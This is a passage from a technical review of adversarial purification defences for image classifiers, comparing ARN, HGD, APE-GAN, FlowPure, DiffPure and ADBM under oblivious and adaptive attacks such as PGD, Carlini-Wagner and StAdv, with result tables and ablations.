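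The L2 results also show that a good Carlini-Wagner score may be weak evidence of robustness. Carlini-Wagner minimises the Euclidean size of the change and L2 APGD limits it, yet the PGD-trained version scored 91.5% under Carlini-Wagner and 16.4% under L2 APGD. FAB, another minimum-norm attack, likewise barely affected either attack-trained version. The damaging attacks were those that use up a fixed budget. Collaert and colleagues do not state the budgets for the AutoAttack tests, so the L∞ and L2 rows are not directly comparable.

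Training on PGD may have failed against L2 attacks because the PGD training images never changed any value by more than 0.05, while an L2 attack can change some values by much more. The Carlini-Wagner training images had no such cap. Square Attack caused trouble for both defences because it alters the image in square patches, so its perturbations look unlike those in either training set. On CIFAR-100, its L∞ version reduced accuracy to 18.1% for the defence trained on PGD and 32.0% for the one trained on Carlini-Wagner.

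An attacker who can try several methods will use the most effective one, so the lowest figure in each column matters more than the average. Over these eight attacks, the lowest figure was 10.0% for the version trained on PGD, 46.7% for the one trained on Carlini-Wagner and 88.5% for the one trained on Gaussian noise. Training on noise transferred best because it did not tailor the network to any attack, but it reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six points.

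### ARN: a loss designed for transfer

FlowPure varies the training examples and leaves the loss alone. ARN, the adversarial noise removing network of Zhou and colleagues, instead uses a loss meant to help a network generalise from a few training attacks to others. An encoder converts the attacked image into features, and a decoder rebuilds a clean image from them. The two parts minimise different sums:

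encoder: pixel loss + λ₁ · attack-confusion loss + λ₂ · normalisation term

decoder: pixel loss + θ · discriminator loss

The pixel and discriminator losses are of the same kinds as APE-GAN's. The other two terms are specific to ARN.

The attack-confusion loss uses a second discriminator, which looks at the encoder's features and tries to work out which training attack produced the image. If there are K training attacks and the discriminator assigns probability pₖ to attack k, the encoder minimises

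−(1/K) · Σₖ log pₖ

The encoder is trained with a loss that is lowest when the discriminator assigns every attack the same probability. With two attacks, the loss is 0.69 if the discriminator assigns 0.5 to each, and 1.20 if it assigns 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other. The encoder therefore learns to discard whatever distinguishes one attack from another. Zhou and colleagues call the remaining features "attack-invariant features".

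The normalisation term addresses a limitation of the first. Two similar training attacks do not represent the full range of possible attacks, so features that hide the difference between them may still change under a third. Let Pₖ be the distribution of features for images from attack k. The term is

(1/K) · Σₖ KL( Pₖ ‖ N(0, I) )

It pulls the features from every training attack towards the same standard Gaussian distribution, in the hope that features from an unseen attack will follow that distribution too.

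Neither term directly requires the encoder to remove an attack. If two attacks leave the same harmful trace in the features, the discriminator cannot use it to tell them apart, so the confusion loss does not penalise it. Only the pixel loss compares the result with a clean image. The defence therefore still depends on the choice of training attacks, although the loss is intended to reduce that dependence.

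#### Three losses and two sets of attacks

Zhou and colleagues trained ARN, HGD and APE-GAN on the same two pairs of attacks. One pair was untargeted and targeted PGD, both L∞ attacks, and the other was untargeted PGD and DDN, an L2 attack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 under untargeted, oblivious attacks, with a budget of 8/255 for PGD. StAdv is the pixel-shifting attack also used to test DiffPure.

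| Defence and training pair | Clean | PGD | DDN | Carlini-Wagner | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN, two PGD attacks | 76.9% | 55.6% | 67.6% | 76.8% | 52.8% |
| APE-GAN, DDN and PGD | 75.8% | 54.0% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 50.1% |
| HGD, two PGD attacks | 89.6% | 60.6% | 84.0% | 86.7% | 57.1% |
| HGD, DDN and PGD | 90.6% | 58.4% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
| ARN, two PGD attacks | 91.8% | 61.3% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 63.2% |
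| ARN, DDN and PGD | 91.8% | 59.7% | 89.8% | 87.8% | 62.3% |

ARN trained on PGD had the highest accuracy under Carlini-Wagner, but this does not show better transfer. Compared with clean images, accuracy under the attack fell by 3.3 points with ARN, 2.8 with HGD and only 0.1 with APE-GAN. ARN led HGD by 2.2 points on clean images and 1.8 under Carlini-Wagner, so the lead came from damaging images less. APE-GAN still had the lowest accuracy under the attack because the classifier mislabelled nearly a quarter of even clean images after APE-GAN processed them.

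The results under StAdv are better evidence for ARN's loss. ARN led HGD by 6.1 points with the first training pair and 11.8 with the second, both much larger than the difference on clean images. Under an attack that moves brightness between neighbouring pixels, ARN scored 75.8% after training on the two PGD attacks, compared with 62.3% for HGD. When Zhou and colleagues raised the PGD budget from 8/255 to 0.05, ARN scored 50.6% and HGD 42.0%.

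Some of the published comparisons make ARN's advantage look larger than it is. Zhou and colleagues highlight a drop in error on MNIST from 50.6% with HGD to 16.8% with ARN under JSMA, an attack that changes few pixels. But APE-GAN's error was 36.5%, and a classifier trained to withstand occlusion had an error of 19.8%, so ARN was the best by only 3 percentage points.

Replacing targeted PGD with DDN in the training set mainly changed accuracy under DDN, which rose by 4.5 to 7.7 points. Under Carlini-Wagner, accuracy fell by 4.2 points for APE-GAN and 0.8 for ARN, and rose by 0.8 for HGD. Training on another L2 attack brought no consistent benefit against Carlini-Wagner, although HGD and ARN had little to gain because they were already within a few points of their clean accuracy.

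#### Removing terms from ARN

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues kept the two PGD training attacks and removed one term at a time. They published the results as a bar chart and describe them in words:

| Term removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Discriminator loss on images | Slightly lower accuracy |
| Normalisation term | Much lower accuracy under StAdv |
| Attack-confusion loss | Poor accuracy under AutoAttack, larger PGD budgets and StAdv |

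Zhou and colleagues' results are the best evidence that a loss can improve transfer to other attacks, because the training attacks stayed the same. The normalisation term helped most against the attack least like PGD, as they intended. They do not describe any effect against Carlini-Wagner.

### Separating the loss from the training examples

Several experiments keep the loss fixed and change the training examples. FlowPure's two attack-trained versions differed by 24.2 points under PGD on CIFAR-100 and by 35.4 points under L2 APGD on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues retrained ARN on MNIST with untargeted PGD and StAdv in place of the original two PGD attacks. Its error under targeted StAdv, which was not in the training set, fell from 13.7% to 7.9%, while its error under untargeted PGD rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. With the original PGD pair, error under targeted StAdv was 36.4% for HGD and 21.4%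 for APE-GAN, so changing the defence and changing the examples both reduced this error.

Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison for AToP, training the same GAN-based purifier once on clean images and once on attacked images. Training on clean images helped recover the clean accuracy lost to AToP's random transformations, while training on attacked images gave the best robust accuracy. All their tests used L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, so the comparison does not extend to Carlini-Wagner.

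Fewer experiments change only the loss. ARN's ablation does, as does Liao and colleagues' comparison of four losses. But Liao and colleagues' tests on Inception v4 attacks changed the source of the perturbations, not the type of attack. The comparison of ARN with HGD and APE-GAN isolates the effect of the loss less well. Zhou and colleagues matched the training attacks but not necessarily the network designs, and the original HGD differed from APE-GAN in architecture as well as loss.

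Comparisons across papers are even weaker evidence. In the CAFD experiments, an HGD network trained on Carlini-Wagner examples scored 53.1% under PGD with a VGG-19, while in the ARN experiments, one trained on PGD examples scored 60.6% with a ResNet-110. Both tests used oblivious attacks with a budget of 8/255. The network trained on PGD did better, as expected, but the gap is far smaller than FlowPure's on CIFAR-100, and the different classifiers could account for much of it.

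*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that its guided purifier beat DiffPure on CIFAR-10 by 8.1 points under L∞ AutoAttack, 8.7 under L2 AutoAttack and 4.4 under StAdv. The similar gains in both norms suggest that the guidance did not make the defence specific to one kind of attack. But the guidance changes how the purifier works after training, so the gains cannot be attributed to a training loss alone. As with DiffPure, AutoAttack may overstate the purifier's robustness.

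### When the attacker knows the cleaning network

Transfer between oblivious attacks is weak evidence of how a defence performs against an attacker who targets the whole pipeline. Collaert and colleagues attacked the whole pipeline on 512 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255, using BPDA and DiffHammer, which here followed the gradients of a shortened version of the purifier. The table gives average accuracy.

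| Purifier | BPDA | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|
| FlowPure, PGD | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| FlowPure, Carlini-Wagner | 23.4% | 1.1% |
| FlowPure, Gaussian | 74.0% | 43.1% |
| DiffPure | 71.7% | 40.6% |
| ADBM | 65.3% | 32.4% |

Both attack-trained versions of FlowPure failed almost completely, although one had trained on PGD with perturbation budgets well above 8/255. Like HGD, both had trained only on attacks against the classifier. The Gaussian version, trained with the same loss, was much more robust. It also adds noise during cleaning and has a different network design, so the training examples alone don't explain the difference.

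It is surprising that ADBM ranks below DiffPure, because *ADBM* reports the opposite order. Collaert and colleagues ran ADBM with a deterministic denoising procedure and DiffPure with a random one, and their classifier and attack differed from those in *ADBM*. Any of these choices could have reversed the order, so the benefit of ADBM's training examples remains uncertain.

ARN also lost most of its advantage. On MNIST, a targeted PGD attack through the whole pipeline, with a budget of 0.3, produced error rates of 58.5% for ARN and 62.5% for HGD. Zhou and colleagues also ran Carlini-Wagner with a cleaning network in the pipeline, but for ARN they computed the attack through APE-GAN and then passed the images to ARN. ARN's error rate was 1.4%, which shows that perturbations tailored to one cleaning network may not work on another. An attacker with a copy of ARN would compute the attack through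 ARN itself. Zhou and colleagues did this for APE-GAN, and the targeted attack produced an error rate of 99.9%.
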